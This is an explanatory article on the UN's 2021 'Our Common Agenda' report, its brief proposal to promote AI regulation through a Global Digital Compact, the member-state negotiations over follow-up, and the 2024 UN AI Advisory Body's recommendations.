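# The UN Secretary-General's 2021 report "Our Common Agenda" and its proposals on artificial intelligence

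## What did the report propose on AI?

*Our Common Agenda* (2021) is a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on how governments could work together on problems that none of them can solve alone. He presented it on 10 September 2021 to the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote. Most of its 131 paragraphs deal with the COVID-19 pandemic, climate change, poverty, peace and the running of the UN itself. Its only proposal on artificial intelligence, made in a single sentence, is that a new agreement on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact, could promote the regulation of AI. Governments adopted a Compact in 2024 that includes commitments on AI.

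### Where the report came from

The General Assembly requested the report a year earlier, in a declaration marking the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, which it adopted without a vote on 21 September 2020 as resolution 75/1 (United Nations, 2020). In the draft text circulated five days before (United Nations, 2020), world leaders made 12 commitments: to leave no one behind, protect the planet, promote peace, abide by international law, put women and girls at the centre, build trust, improve digital cooperation, upgrade the UN, finance it sustainably, boost partnerships, work with youth and be prepared for crises. The leaders also asked the Secretary-General to report back within the Assembly's session with recommendations "to advance our common agenda", which gave the report its title.

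Digital cooperation is the commitment that led to the Compact. *Digital cooperation is key to Our Common Agenda* (2021), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, explains the term as joint work on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology. In their paragraph on digital cooperation, the leaders warned that people could misuse this technology to deepen divisions and undermine human rights, called for safe and affordable access for all, and offered the UN as a place to discuss the remaining issues. They did not mention AI. Guterres added a proposal on AI that no government had requested in that text.

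The Secretary-General spent most of a year collecting ideas. He wrote to the ambassadors of all member states in October 2020 and met the General Assembly informally that December and again in July 2021. Three other tracks ran in parallel: one for experts and former leaders, one for young people, and one for a wide group including civil society, parliaments, cities and companies. In one online exercise overseen by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, more than 1,750 participants in 147 countries produced over 520 proposals.

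The written contributions listed in the United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references* include "The AI Economy needs our global collaboration", by Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google's business in China. The UN noted that listing a contribution did not mean endorsing it. The report's paragraphs on the world economy (72 to 77) cover trade, debt, tax and the shortcomings of GDP, but do not mention AI.

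"Our Common Agenda" organizes its proposals around a choice between two futures. Guterres warned that if states carried on as before, they risked breakdown, with a coronavirus that keeps mutating, warming past 2°C, growing poverty, and international institutions too underfunded to respond. With more solidarity, they could reach a "breakthrough" instead, with shared vaccines, net zero emissions by 2050 and social protection for everyone. Neither scenario mentions AI, and technology has only a small part in both. It fuels division in the breakdown scenario, where new types of warfare also arrive faster than new ways of making peace, while the breakthrough scenario includes an internet connection for everyone.

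### What a Secretary-General's report can do

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and has no vote among its members. He can appoint envoys and advisers, reorganize his own offices and propose ideas to governments, but he cannot commit them to anything. When Guterres presented the report, he said that the UN system would take some proposals forward, while others needed "decisions by Member States" (*Global Crisis Response ‘Too Little, Too Late’, Secretary-General Tells General Assembly*). He could set up the Futures Lab, a new forecasting unit, on his own, but not the Compact.

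The Assembly's resolutions on these matters are recommendations, not law, so AI regulation was still several steps away. States would have to agree to negotiate a Compact and then agree on its contents, and the Compact would then encourage rules that others would have to write and enforce. Guterres seems to have been comfortable with this limited role. "No one wants a world government", he had told the anniversary meeting, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Adopt Declaration Promising Safer, More Resilient World for Future Generations*; he wanted existing states to govern the world better. The Assembly's president, Volkan Bozkir, introduced the presentation with a reminder that the best plans are "mere paper" without sufficient resources, the SDG Knowledge Hub (2021) reported.

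### The sentence on AI

"Our Common Agenda" uses the words "artificial intelligence" three times. In paragraph 41, Guterres gives AI and gene editing as examples of the new technologies that humanity will have to manage over several human life spans, along with a warming planet, ageing populations and the growth of cities. A table of key proposals near the front lists "Promote regulation of artificial intelligence" as the last of six tasks for the Compact. The proposal itself is in paragraph 93.

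That paragraph is mostly about the internet. Guterres urged the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy, to reform itself. He then suggested that the UN, governments, companies and civil society come together to agree on a Compact, building on the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation that he had published in 2020. It would lay down shared principles for the digital future, and he listed five subjects that it might cover:

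- connecting the people who are still offline
- avoiding the fragmentation of the internet
- giving people options as to how others use their data
- applying human rights online
- introducing accountability criteria for discrimination and misleading content

In a final sentence after this list, Guterres added that the Compact might encourage the regulation of AI as well, so that "this is aligned with shared global values".

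The proposal leaves out almost everything a regulator would need to know. Guterres did not specify who should regulate AI, so the wording would allow national parliaments, a UN agency or the companies themselves to do it. He did not name an instrument, which could be anything from a treaty to a voluntary code of conduct. He also did not distinguish between kinds of system, so the proposal covers spam filters as well as programs that decide who gets a loan. He came closest to listing the shared values in paragraph 13, where he named peace, justice, human dignity, equity, tolerance and solidarity as values present in every culture. These are so broad that two governments with opposite policies on face recognition in public places could each claim to uphold all six.

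The wording is also ambiguous, because "this" may refer to AI or to its regulation. If it refers to AI, Guterres was asking for rules that make the technology respect certain values. If it refers to regulation, he was asking governments to bring their separate rules into line with a common standard, which could in principle leave the technology much as it is.

The report's sentence on AI reads like a placeholder next to its proposals on outer space two paragraphs earlier. There, Guterres called for a mix of binding and non-binding norms, a global regime to coordinate space traffic and new instruments against the weaponization of space. Some vagueness is normal in a report like this, because a Secretary-General who writes the outcome before states have agreed to negotiate is likely to annoy them. The five internet subjects are also little more than headings.

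### Digital technology as a global public good

Guterres put the Compact under the heading "Reclaiming the digital commons", in a chapter on global public goods. A public good, such as street lighting, serves a whole community. A global public good, as he used the term in paragraph 61, is one that no state can adequately provide alone and that concerns the welfare of humanity. He gave world peace and the rules of international civil aviation as traditional examples, and in paragraph 92 he counted the internet as a global public good too.

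The internet only partly fits the term "global public good". Economists usually reserve the term for things from which nobody can be excluded, but by Guterres's own figures 3.8 billion people were still offline, and commercial interests dominated the network. He admitted that the concept has no agreed definition. The label seems best read as a claim about what the internet ought to be. If digital technology is a global public good, then leaving it to a handful of companies or governments is a failure, and the UN, with nearly every state as a member, has a reason to step in. The label also allowed the advisory board he was about to appoint to consider digital matters, since its task was to identify global public goods that needed better governance.

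"Our Common Agenda" treated AI as part of its broader digital agenda. Guterres never called AI itself a public good, and the harms he listed in paragraph 92 are those of the 2010s internet: unaccountable technology companies, online harassment of women, gender bias in design, and digital surveillance and manipulation. He did not connect these harms to AI, though it plays a part in several of them.

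### How the passage looked in 2021

The report's date explains much of how it treated AI. Guterres presented it more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, few governments saw general-purpose AI as pressing, and senior UN officials spoke of AI as one digital technology among others. In 2021, Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed told the Assembly of the promise of digital technologies "from artificial intelligence to blockchain" (*With Almost Half of World's Population Still Offline*). In his September speech, Guterres warned that technology was moving ahead "without guard rails" and described the Compact as a way to make new technologies a force for good, but he did not mention artificial intelligence by name. The SDG Knowledge Hub's summary left out both AI and the Compact.

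By May 2023 the emphasis had changed. In the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), which developed the proposal, Guterres named AI governance as one of three areas that urgently needed cooperation.

The date only partly excuses the brevity of the passage on AI, because Guterres's staff had material for a longer one. They had Lee's paper, and their list of references also includes *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk to humanity's survival in the coming century.

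### Autonomous weapons, catastrophic risk and human rights

Three other parts of the report bear on AI without naming it. The most concrete concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In paragraph 89, Guterres proposed a "new agenda for peace" with six areas of work. Under the first, the reduction of strategic risks, he asked for "internationally agreed limits" on such weapons, but he did not say what the limits should be or whether they should be binding. This wording was softer than the rest of the sentence, which sought a ban on cyberattacks against civilian infrastructure and a time frame for eliminating nuclear weapons.

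Paragraphs 97 to 101 are about catastrophic and existential risks, the second meaning dangers to humanity's survival. Guterres argued that technological advances, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to people had made such events more likely on several fronts. He said states should define these risks better but should not wait to act. He appealed to the precautionary principle of environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against a serious threat. His examples were another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast environmental disaster, or "something completely different", such as technological or scientific developments "gone awry" for lack of ethical and regulatory frameworks. That last description fits an AI catastrophe well, but it would also fit an accident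 with an engineered virus. Large-scale disinformation was the only information-age danger he called an existential risk, in paragraph 26.

Two proposals followed from this:

- The UN would publish a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years, with help from the Futures Lab and a network of outside experts.
- States would agree in advance on an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN bodies, international lenders, companies and researchers in a global crisis. It would have no permanent staff or seat. It would start automatically once a crisis was large enough, whatever the cause, and shut down by criteria that states had also fixed beforehand.

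Guterres wanted preparations that work for any type of crisis, so they could cover AI without mentioning it. The drawback is that they don't require anyone to consider AI in particular. The Emergency Platform would act after something had gone wrong, and the proposed Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report would come out every five years, a long interval for a technology that changed as much as AI did in the five years after 2021.

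In paragraph 35, Guterres suggested that states update or clarify how existing human rights standards apply to "frontier issues" in technology. He listed freedom of speech, hate speech, privacy, the "right to be forgotten" and neuro-technology. The list does not include automated decisions about people, probably the most familiar human rights problem with AI at the time.

### The route to a Summit of the Future

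In paragraphs 102 and 103, Guterres explained how these proposals would become an agreement. He would first appoint a High-level Advisory Board led by former heads of state or government, later named the Board on Effective Multilateralism. (This is not the expert body on AI that he formed in 2023.) The board would identify the global public goods, and perhaps other areas, where governance most needed improvement, and propose options. After the board reported, world leaders would meet with companies and civil society at a Summit of the Future during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2023. Member states would still decide what to govern and how.

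In paragraph 62 of "Our Common Agenda", Guterres said he did not think better governance of global public goods required new institutions. Accordingly, the report proposes no AI agency or scientific panel on AI. Guterres twice cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, as a model for supplying reliable evidence, and he wanted to revive a general Scientific Advisory Board for his own office, but he did not connect either body with AI.

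The summit was to have up to seven tracks, at least three of which would have involved AI. The Compact, with its sentence on regulation, belonged to the track on digital technology. Autonomous weapons fell under peace and security, and technology "gone awry" under major risks. The remaining tracks were for global public goods in general, sustainable development after 2030, outer space and future generations. No track or group of negotiators would have had AI as its subject. States later moved the summit to September 2024.

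## How did member states receive the report?

Member states welcomed the report, then argued for most of a year about who would decide how to follow it up. Guterres had proposed a multi-stakeholder track for the Global Digital Compact that would include companies, civil society and technical experts as well as states. Many developing countries wanted the whole follow-up to stay intergovernmental, with only states negotiating and deciding. Few member states objected to the Compact itself, and hardly any discussed the idea that it could promote the regulation of AI.

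### The resolution of November 2021

Governments first discussed how to handle the report's 90 proposals at an informal meeting on 25 October 2021, according to IISD's *UN Member States Begin Discussing Proposals in Our Common Agenda*. The EU, the Nordic countries and two mixed groups of richer and poorer states wanted to start with a short procedural resolution. Pakistan, speaking for a group of like-minded countries, said they "don't want to be rushed into adopting any resolution" and preferred to debate the contents first in an open-ended working group, which any state can join. Canada said that nobody wanted to rush into decisions, but that a resolution could set up the process for making them. India asked for a purely procedural text and negotiations that were fair to developing countries, so that the report would be "owned by all of us".

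Nine days later Denmark, Fiji, Georgia, Mexico, Qatar, Rwanda, Singapore and Sweden submitted a draft resolution, which IISD's *Governments Table Procedural Resolution on Our Common Agenda* summarized. Other delegations proposed amendments. The Assembly's new president, Abdulla Shahid of the Maldives, postponed the decision planned for 11 November to give delegations time to look for common ground, as he told ambassadors in the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the PGA Regarding OCA Draft Resolution* (2021). On 15 November the Assembly adopted a revised text by consensus as resolution 76/6. By then 166 of the 193 member states had sponsored it, according to IISD.

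The two versions differ in a few words:

| | First draft, 3 November | Adopted text, 15 November |
|---|---|---|
| States welcome the report as a basis for | "further engagement" | "further consideration" |
| States ask Guterres to | "initiate follow-up action", including through consultations | "inform Member States" and consult them on his proposals for such action |
| States begin intergovernmental | "consultations" on the proposals | "consideration" of the proposals |

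The most important change is in the middle row. Under the first draft, states would have told Guterres to act, partly by consulting them. He could have cited the resolution as his authority to start work, and a government that disliked the result would have had to find a way to stop him. Under the adopted text, he had to bring his ideas to governments and persuade them, which shifted the burden from states that objected to a proposal to states that supported it.

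The first draft would still have given him little freedom, because it limited him to "existing mandates". The sponsors later dropped that phrase, perhaps because they had less need to limit him once they were no longer asking him to act. Both versions also tied his follow-up to agreements that states had already made, such as the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030. The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Follow-up to the report of the Secretary-General entitled "Our Common Agenda"* (2021), does not mention the Compact or AI, so the Compact depended on the process that the Assembly asked its president to organize.

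Despite the consensus, some governments used the meeting on 15 November to say how they wanted the proposals handled. Pakistan hoped that states could examine each proposal closely and decide on it, IISD reported. Cuba wanted a balanced process that considered every member's views, and Belarus asked for "transparent, unhurried" negotiations that followed the Assembly's usual practices.

The resolution left Guterres free to use his existing powers. By March 2022 he had appointed the Board on Effective Multilateralism, led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden.

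### What governments said about the Compact and AI

Shahid organized the follow-up as five rounds of consultations between 10 February and 11 March 2022. At the close, the UN General Assembly (2022) reported more than 350 statements by member states and observers, and ten panels with UN officials and outside speakers. The rounds led to summaries rather than decisions. Shahid compared them to a fishing trip on which the boats were full and no hooks had caught on the reef, but nobody was back on shore yet.

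Member states discussed digital cooperation in the third round, on 21 and 22 February, alongside peace, outer space, human rights and international law. Each country had three minutes to speak, and each group of countries had five. A diplomat who read only the official agenda, the UN General Assembly's *Frameworks for a peaceful world* (2022), would not have known that the report had proposed anything on AI. The agenda's annex quotes the report's paragraph on the Compact but leaves out the list of possible subjects and the sentence on regulating AI. It also reduces the passage on strategic risks to its heading, which leaves out the call for limits on autonomous weapons.

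Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN. In the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2022), he took note "with appreciation" of the recommendations on digital cooperation but did not name the Compact. He listed nine issues that mattered to the group. AI was sixth, between data protection and the fragmentation of the internet, and he said nothing more about it. The list began with the digital economy, access to networks, technology transfer and investment in infrastructure, so the group's main interest was getting the technology. Akram also warned against politicizing technical issues and duplicating the work of other UN bodies.

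Singapore's UN mission was much warmer in its *Joint Statement on Digital Cooperation* (2022), which it made on behalf of 17 countries, including Finland, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Rwanda. They welcomed the Compact by name, called the digital space a global commons and said the UN was a place where small and developing states could make themselves heard. They wanted the Compact to focus on closing digital divides, because there was broad agreement on that and early successes would build momentum. They also wanted companies, academics and civil society to take part. They did not mention AI.

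Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Singapore all belong to the Group of 77, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries. A bloc that large tends to say only what its most cautious members will accept, and some of the others evidently wanted to say more.

Switzerland read a third text the same day on behalf of 58 states and the EU. This text, published by its UN mission as the *Joint Statement relating to the Global Digital Compact* (2022), contains the most direct request for a multi-stakeholder process. The governments, which included Japan, Senegal, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, urged Guterres to begin by inviting views from everyone through existing meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum. They argued that people who helped shape the Compact would feel some ownership of it. They did not mention AI either.

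AI had a small part in two European statements. In the *EU Statement* (2022), the EU's ambassador, Olof Skoog, called for a "human centric" Compact based on human rights and offered to share the EU's expertise on AI, data protection and digital markets. The European Commission had proposed a detailed law on AI, the AI Act, ten months earlier, but Skoog did not suggest that the Compact should contain anything similar. In *Statement by Ambassador Leendertse at the third thematic consultation* (2022), Germany's ambassador went a little further, saying that responsible use of AI that respected human rights was key for societies and economies. She pointed to Germany's national AI strategy and its founding membership of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that work together on AI, but did not call for regulation.

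The Group of 77's statement covered China. Neither the United States nor Russia signed the statements that Singapore and Switzerland read. In a later written contribution, the United States supported an inclusive process and a Compact that was "appropriately scoped and rights-respecting", which suggests it wanted a fairly narrow agreement.

Some governments had more urgent concerns. Russia invaded Ukraine three days after the debate. Pakistan's national statement concentrated on disputes between states, military alliances and the Security Council (Pakistan's UN mission, *Ambassador Munir Akram delivered Statement for the OCA Thematic Cluster-III*, 2022).

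On 22 March Guterres told the UN's Economic and Social Council that the Compact had strong support from member states, according to IISD's *Our Common Agenda Proposals Advance*. This was a fair claim, since the lists that Singapore and Switzerland read out contain 66 different states, about a third of the membership, and the Group of 77 had not opposed the idea. But the support was for an agreement on connectivity, human rights and the internet, so it is very little evidence of whether governments wanted the UN to promote the regulation of AI.

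### States alone, or states and others

The sharpest criticism of the multi-stakeholder approach came from civil society, one of the groups it was supposed to include. Amay Korjan spoke on 22 February for IT for Change, an Indian organization that works on digital justice. In *Input into the Informal Consultations on Secretary-General's "Our Common Agenda"*, Korjan (2022) agreed that the world needed a Compact, but argued that partnerships with companies had a record of entrenching corporate interests. He said they had weakened the public sector and given private firms control of public data systems. He argued that a Compact negotiated this way would let the largest technology companies dominate the writing of the rules meant for them.

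Korjan also attacked the report's claim that better governance did not require new institutions. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had called for an international framework to govern data, and he wanted a new, democratic body of states to make policy for the internet and digital technology. The Group of 77 also wanted governments to be in charge, but it was worried about duplication and had not asked for a new body. Korjan did not mention AI by name, but his point applies to it with some force because a few companies hold most of the expertise a regulator would need.

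Supporters of outside participation replied in the last round of consultations, on 10 March. Silvio Gonzato, the European Union's deputy ambassador, argued that involving civil society, parliaments, companies and academics would improve decisions and make the UN more legitimate. He said this would not threaten the principle that decisions "eventually rest with the Member States". He added that civil society groups already had a right to take part in the UN's work, but that political interests were holding up their accreditation. The United Kingdom's ambassador, Woodward, argued in *Thinking bigger than the UN membership to solve global issues* that governments could not solve the most complex problems by themselves, partly because the money needed ran into the trillions.

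In its reply the same day, the Group of 77 supported civil society's participation under the existing rules and stressed that negotiation and decision-making had to remain intergovernmental. It asked for details of almost every new channel Guterres had suggested, from contact points for civil society in each UN body to an advisory group for local governments. It also asked who would sit on his advisory boards and called for a fair geographical balance.

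Neither side proposed giving companies a vote, so they disagreed mainly about influence before the vote. Whoever helps choose the topics and write the first draft can shape an agreement without voting on it, and large companies and well-funded organizations, many of them based in rich countries, are well placed to do that. But keeping them out of the formal process would not stop them from lobbying governments in private. The EU's argument is strongest for groups that have no way to influence an agreement outside the formal process, while Korjan's is strongest for companies that already have many.

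### The rules for the summit

The dispute peaked in the summer of 2022, when two ambassadors, Carolyn Schwalger and Mohamed Hassan, led talks on the rules for the Summit of the Future. Guterres wanted to hold it in September 2023. The main argument for that date was urgency. The pandemic had set back the SDGs, and he said his proposals would "turbocharge" work on them. The countries that spoke with Singapore in February had warned that digital divides would widen and leave many nations behind if governments did not act urgently. Those that spoke with Switzerland had welcomed the idea of agreeing on the Compact by 2023. Consultations had been running since the autumn of 2021, and a long gap could lose the interest they had built up.

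In a statement of 28 July 2022, the Group of 77 argued that its members could not keep up, listing the other high-level events due in 2023 on the SDGs, health coverage, climate action and finance for development. It asked for enough time between negotiating sessions, and for the UN to pay for at least one delegate from every developing country to attend the summit's preparatory meetings. It thought that describing the summit as multi-stakeholder "might be premature". It also complained that the organizers' plans were overwhelmingly about improving global governance and included little about keeping promises states had already made. A week later the group added that the summit must not compete with the one on the SDGs.

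Both sides claimed to be protecting poorer states. Supporters of an early summit feared that these states would lose out while the UN deliberated, and the Group of 77 feared that they would lose out because their diplomats were busy in other meetings. The group's complaint was easier to verify, because when it issued its statement on 16 August, small delegations were also handling talks on a UN youth office, a declaration on future generations and a treaty on the high seas, during what was normally the holiday season.

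In the same statement, the group objected to a plan to request another report from Guterres, with recommendations for the summit. It argued that he had already submitted a comprehensive report, and that a new one would come out the following year, when states would already be negotiating and would have no time to study it. The objection was also about control, because a report that arrives just before a negotiation can easily become its first draft. The organizers removed the request, and on 1 September the Group of 77 thanked them. But Guterres did not need a request to publish his views, and he set them out in 2023 in a series of policy briefs, including the one on the Compact.

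The Assembly adopted the rules without a vote on 8 September 2022, as resolution 76/307. It moved the summit to 22 and 23 September 2024, with a preparatory ministerial meeting on 18 September 2023, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly Resolution A/RES/76/307* (2022). States would negotiate the outcome among themselves and agree on it by consensus before the summit. The Group of 77 had won on the main points, while supporters of the report had secured a firm date and a title for the outcome, "A Pact for the Future".

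The group joined the consensus but complained in its explanation of position that the organizers had consulted delegations without ever holding a session in which they could negotiate with each other. States also had less than 24 hours to object to the final text before it counted as agreed, which the group called unprecedented. It had reservations about the title "Pact for the Future" too, because it thought the name prejudged a process that had not begun. This objection came late, since Akram had already used the name in his own speech on 4 August.

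The extra year mattered for AI, though nobody had asked for it for that reason. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months after the Assembly adopted the rules. A summit in September 2023 would have taken place a month before Guterres formed his expert body on AI, and governments would have had to agree on the Compact without that body's advice.

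## How did the UN's expert body on AI come about, and what did it recommend?

The plan for an AI advisory body is older than "Our Common Agenda". *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, traces it to the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which Guterres published in June 2020, three months before the General Assembly requested "Our Common Agenda". He formed the body only in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. Its members recommended seven new institutions and programmes, none with power over states or companies, and decided not to recommend an international AI agency yet.

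### From the Roadmap to ChatGPT

Guterres based his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (UN document A/74/821) on the work of a panel on digital cooperation that he had set up in 2018. In it, he described three problems with international work on AI: developing countries were largely absent from the main forums, more than 160 sets of AI principles had no common platform to connect them, and governments lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. He said he intended to establish an advisory body of member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups to offer guidance and share good practice.

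"Our Common Agenda" does not mention this plan, and the UN's later accounts of the body skip from 2020 to 2023 without explanation. Low interest among governments is a plausible reason. The body needed states to join as members, and hardly any governments said much about AI when they debated the report in 2022.

Guterres revived the idea in his policy brief on the Compact, dated 25 April 2023 and published in May, which asked member states to establish the body within the "Global Data Compact" (apparently a slip for the Global Digital Compact). States were not due to adopt the Compact until September 2024, so the body would probably not have met before then. But on 12 June 2023 he announced he would create it himself.

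The Secretary-General attributed the timing to generative AI. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he pointed to a year of extraordinary advances in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators. He later recalled starting the body as generative AI "exploded in popularity" (United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*). The follow-up to "Our Common Agenda" also gave the body a date to work towards, with its final report due by 31 August 2024, three weeks before the Summit of the Future.

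### The proposals of 2023

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism published *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* in the spring of 2023. The board warned that unregulated growth of transformative AI posed "massive – even existential – risks", stronger language than Guterres had used about AI in 2021. It found that national and regional rules were fragmented, gave poorer countries little say and lagged far behind the private sector. It also worried about military misuse. Its remedies included a fund to research and prepare for existential risks from AI, and Guterres asked governments to consider this proposal.

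In the policy brief, the single sentence of 2021 grew into a chapter on AI and a page of proposed actions. Guterres wrote that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot, and that companies were racing to sell systems before anyone had fully assessed the consequences. Besides creating the advisory body, the United Nations brief asked member states to:

- start a joint research effort with industry to make AI safe, interpretable and aligned with human values
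- consider requiring a minimum share of AI investment to go to governance
- agree on guidelines for particular sectors with industry associations
- document harm caused by AI systems and develop ways to redress it
- train regulators and judges
- consider prohibiting uses that human rights law cannot justify

IT for Change, which had criticized plans for the Compact in 2022, thought this was too weak. In Bot Populi, five of its members agreed with much of Guterres's diagnosis but argued that AI needed more than an "advisory" mechanism. They wrote that large companies ran their models across borders with impunity, so better national regulation would not be enough without international rules. They also complained that Guterres had called self-regulation inadequate but then relied on voluntary reform.

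They overstated the case slightly. They quoted the phrase "practical guidance" as a sign of weakness, but it comes from Guterres's proposal for a separate human rights service. He wanted the AI body to suggest options for internationally agreed measures. Governments could ignore those options, though, and even in the strongest items on his list he only asked them to "consider" acting.

Guterres went further in public on 12 June, when he said he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities (China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body*, 2023). Some AI executives had already proposed one (Inquirer's *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, 2023). In July he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation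 Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models (Global Issues' *Guterres calls for AI 'that bridges divides', rather than pushing us apart*, 2023).

IAEA inspectors check whether states keep their promises, ICAO sets safety standards for aviation, and the climate panel assesses research, so by naming all three Guterres left open how much power he wanted the new entity to have. He did say that it should "establish and administer" agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance, which is more than the climate panel does. The AI Advisory Body would be a first step and report on the options by the end of the year, according to The Business Standard's *UN chief warns of risks of artificial intelligence*.

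### Who sat on the AI Advisory Body

According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations. Governments could nominate candidates, and anyone could answer a public call. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The other members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, and academics from China, Russia, South Africa and elsewhere.

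All the members served in a personal capacity, whereas the 2020 plan would have made states and UN agencies members. Because the members were individuals, Guterres did not have to wait for governments to agree, but no government had committed itself to the result. Donors paid for the small secretariat.

The members published an interim report in December 2023, as the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* page records. It contained five principles:

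- AI governance should include everyone and benefit everyone.
- It should serve the public interest.
- It should develop in step with the governance of data.
- It should be universal and involve companies and civil society.
- It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the SDGs.

The members also wanted to decide which functions global governance needed before choosing an institution. They then held 18 specialist discussions with more than 500 participants and received over 250 written submissions. Some respondents said the interim report had neglected how companies obtain training data, and the members included a recommendation on this in the final report.

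### The survey of experts

In May 2024 the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the AI Advisory Body. It asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months, overall and in 14 areas. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned overall. The results for some of the areas were:

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
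|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalized groups | 67% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems, such as loss of human control | under 50% |

The office invited its own and the members' contacts, then added people whom respondents recommended, so the respondents were not a random sample of AI experts. Half of them came from the UN's group of Western countries. The short time frame probably also affected the order of concerns, because someone who expected humans to lose control of AI in ten years could still report little concern about the next 18 months.

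### The seven recommendations

The final report represents a majority consensus, so no member necessarily endorsed every point. Its starting point was who had been left out. Among seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made seven recommendations in response:

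1. A scientific panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on uses for the SDGs, and extra reports when new dangers emerged. It would start with 30 to 50 unpaid experts, whom states could nominate or who could nominate themselves. It would mostly assess existing research.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments together twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to compare rules and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. Companies and civil society would join for part of each session. All states could attend, or a rotating group with a fair regional balance.
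3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards for AI and identify gaps. Standards bodies, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel would take part. The number of AI standards from the main international bodies had grown from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but they had no agreed definitions of terms such as "fairness" and "safety".
4. A capacity development network would link training centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region. They would teach officials about AI governance and give local researchers access to computing power and data.
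5. A global fund for AI would pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools in countries that could not afford them, partly through that network. Governments, companies and philanthropists would contribute money or services, and all three would have seats on its board, together with civil society and UN agencies.
6. A global AI data framework would set out common principles for training data, including where it came from, and offer model contracts for sharing it. A UN agency, such as the UN's trade law commission, would start the process. The framework would not be binding law or create new data rights.
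7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General. It would be small, use existing UN resources first, borrow some of its staff from other UN agencies and deal with civilian uses of AI.

Governments later took up the first two in the Compact. The members estimated a cost only for the fund, at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. That was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023, but a lot for the UN to raise. They reported that the UN's existing Joint SDG Fund received about $58 million in 2023, and that private companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017.

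Even the full $1 billion would not have made poorer countries competitive at the frontier of AI. The members knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, and $1 billion would pay for only about 14 such runs. They acknowledged this limit and said the aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", with small and medium-sized models for uses such as advising farmers in their own languages.

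### Why they did not recommend an agency

Guterres had asked the body's members to consider the functions, form and timing of a new international agency. They said they did not recommend one mainly because nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and because member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organization. They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

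The AI Advisory Body doubted that existing agencies could serve as a template. The IAEA monitors specific materials, and the weapons it is meant to prevent are expensive to build and hard to hide. The Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be inexpensive and easy to hide. ICAO can concentrate on civilian aircraft because they are easy to tell apart from military ones, while the same general-purpose AI model can serve both civilian and military users.

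Three developments could change their minds:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that "superintelligence" was emerging, which they did not see in the systems of 2024

An agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states were keeping their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

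These thresholds are hard to apply. Some people the members consulted already feared human extinction, so they might have said the first threshold had been met. The members also admitted that, given the speed and opacity of AI, waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. They proposed that the scientific panel watch for warning signs and that member states make any decision. This would provide earlier warning, but states would still have to negotiate an agency afterwards, and the ban on chemical weapons, the members' own example, took from 1899 to 1993.

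### Binding rules, or a smaller role for the UN

IT for Change's criticism of the policy brief also applies to the final report. Under the seven recommendations, a company could release a dangerous model without breaking any new international rule. The members' best defence is that rules usually follow a shared understanding of the problem, and that non-binding standards can work. They cited the Financial Action Task Force, which has no treaty behind it but reviews how countries deal with money laundering and damages the reputation of those that do badly. But they proposed no such reviews for AI, and they wrote that the history of nuclear controls shows that good norms are "necessary but not sufficient".

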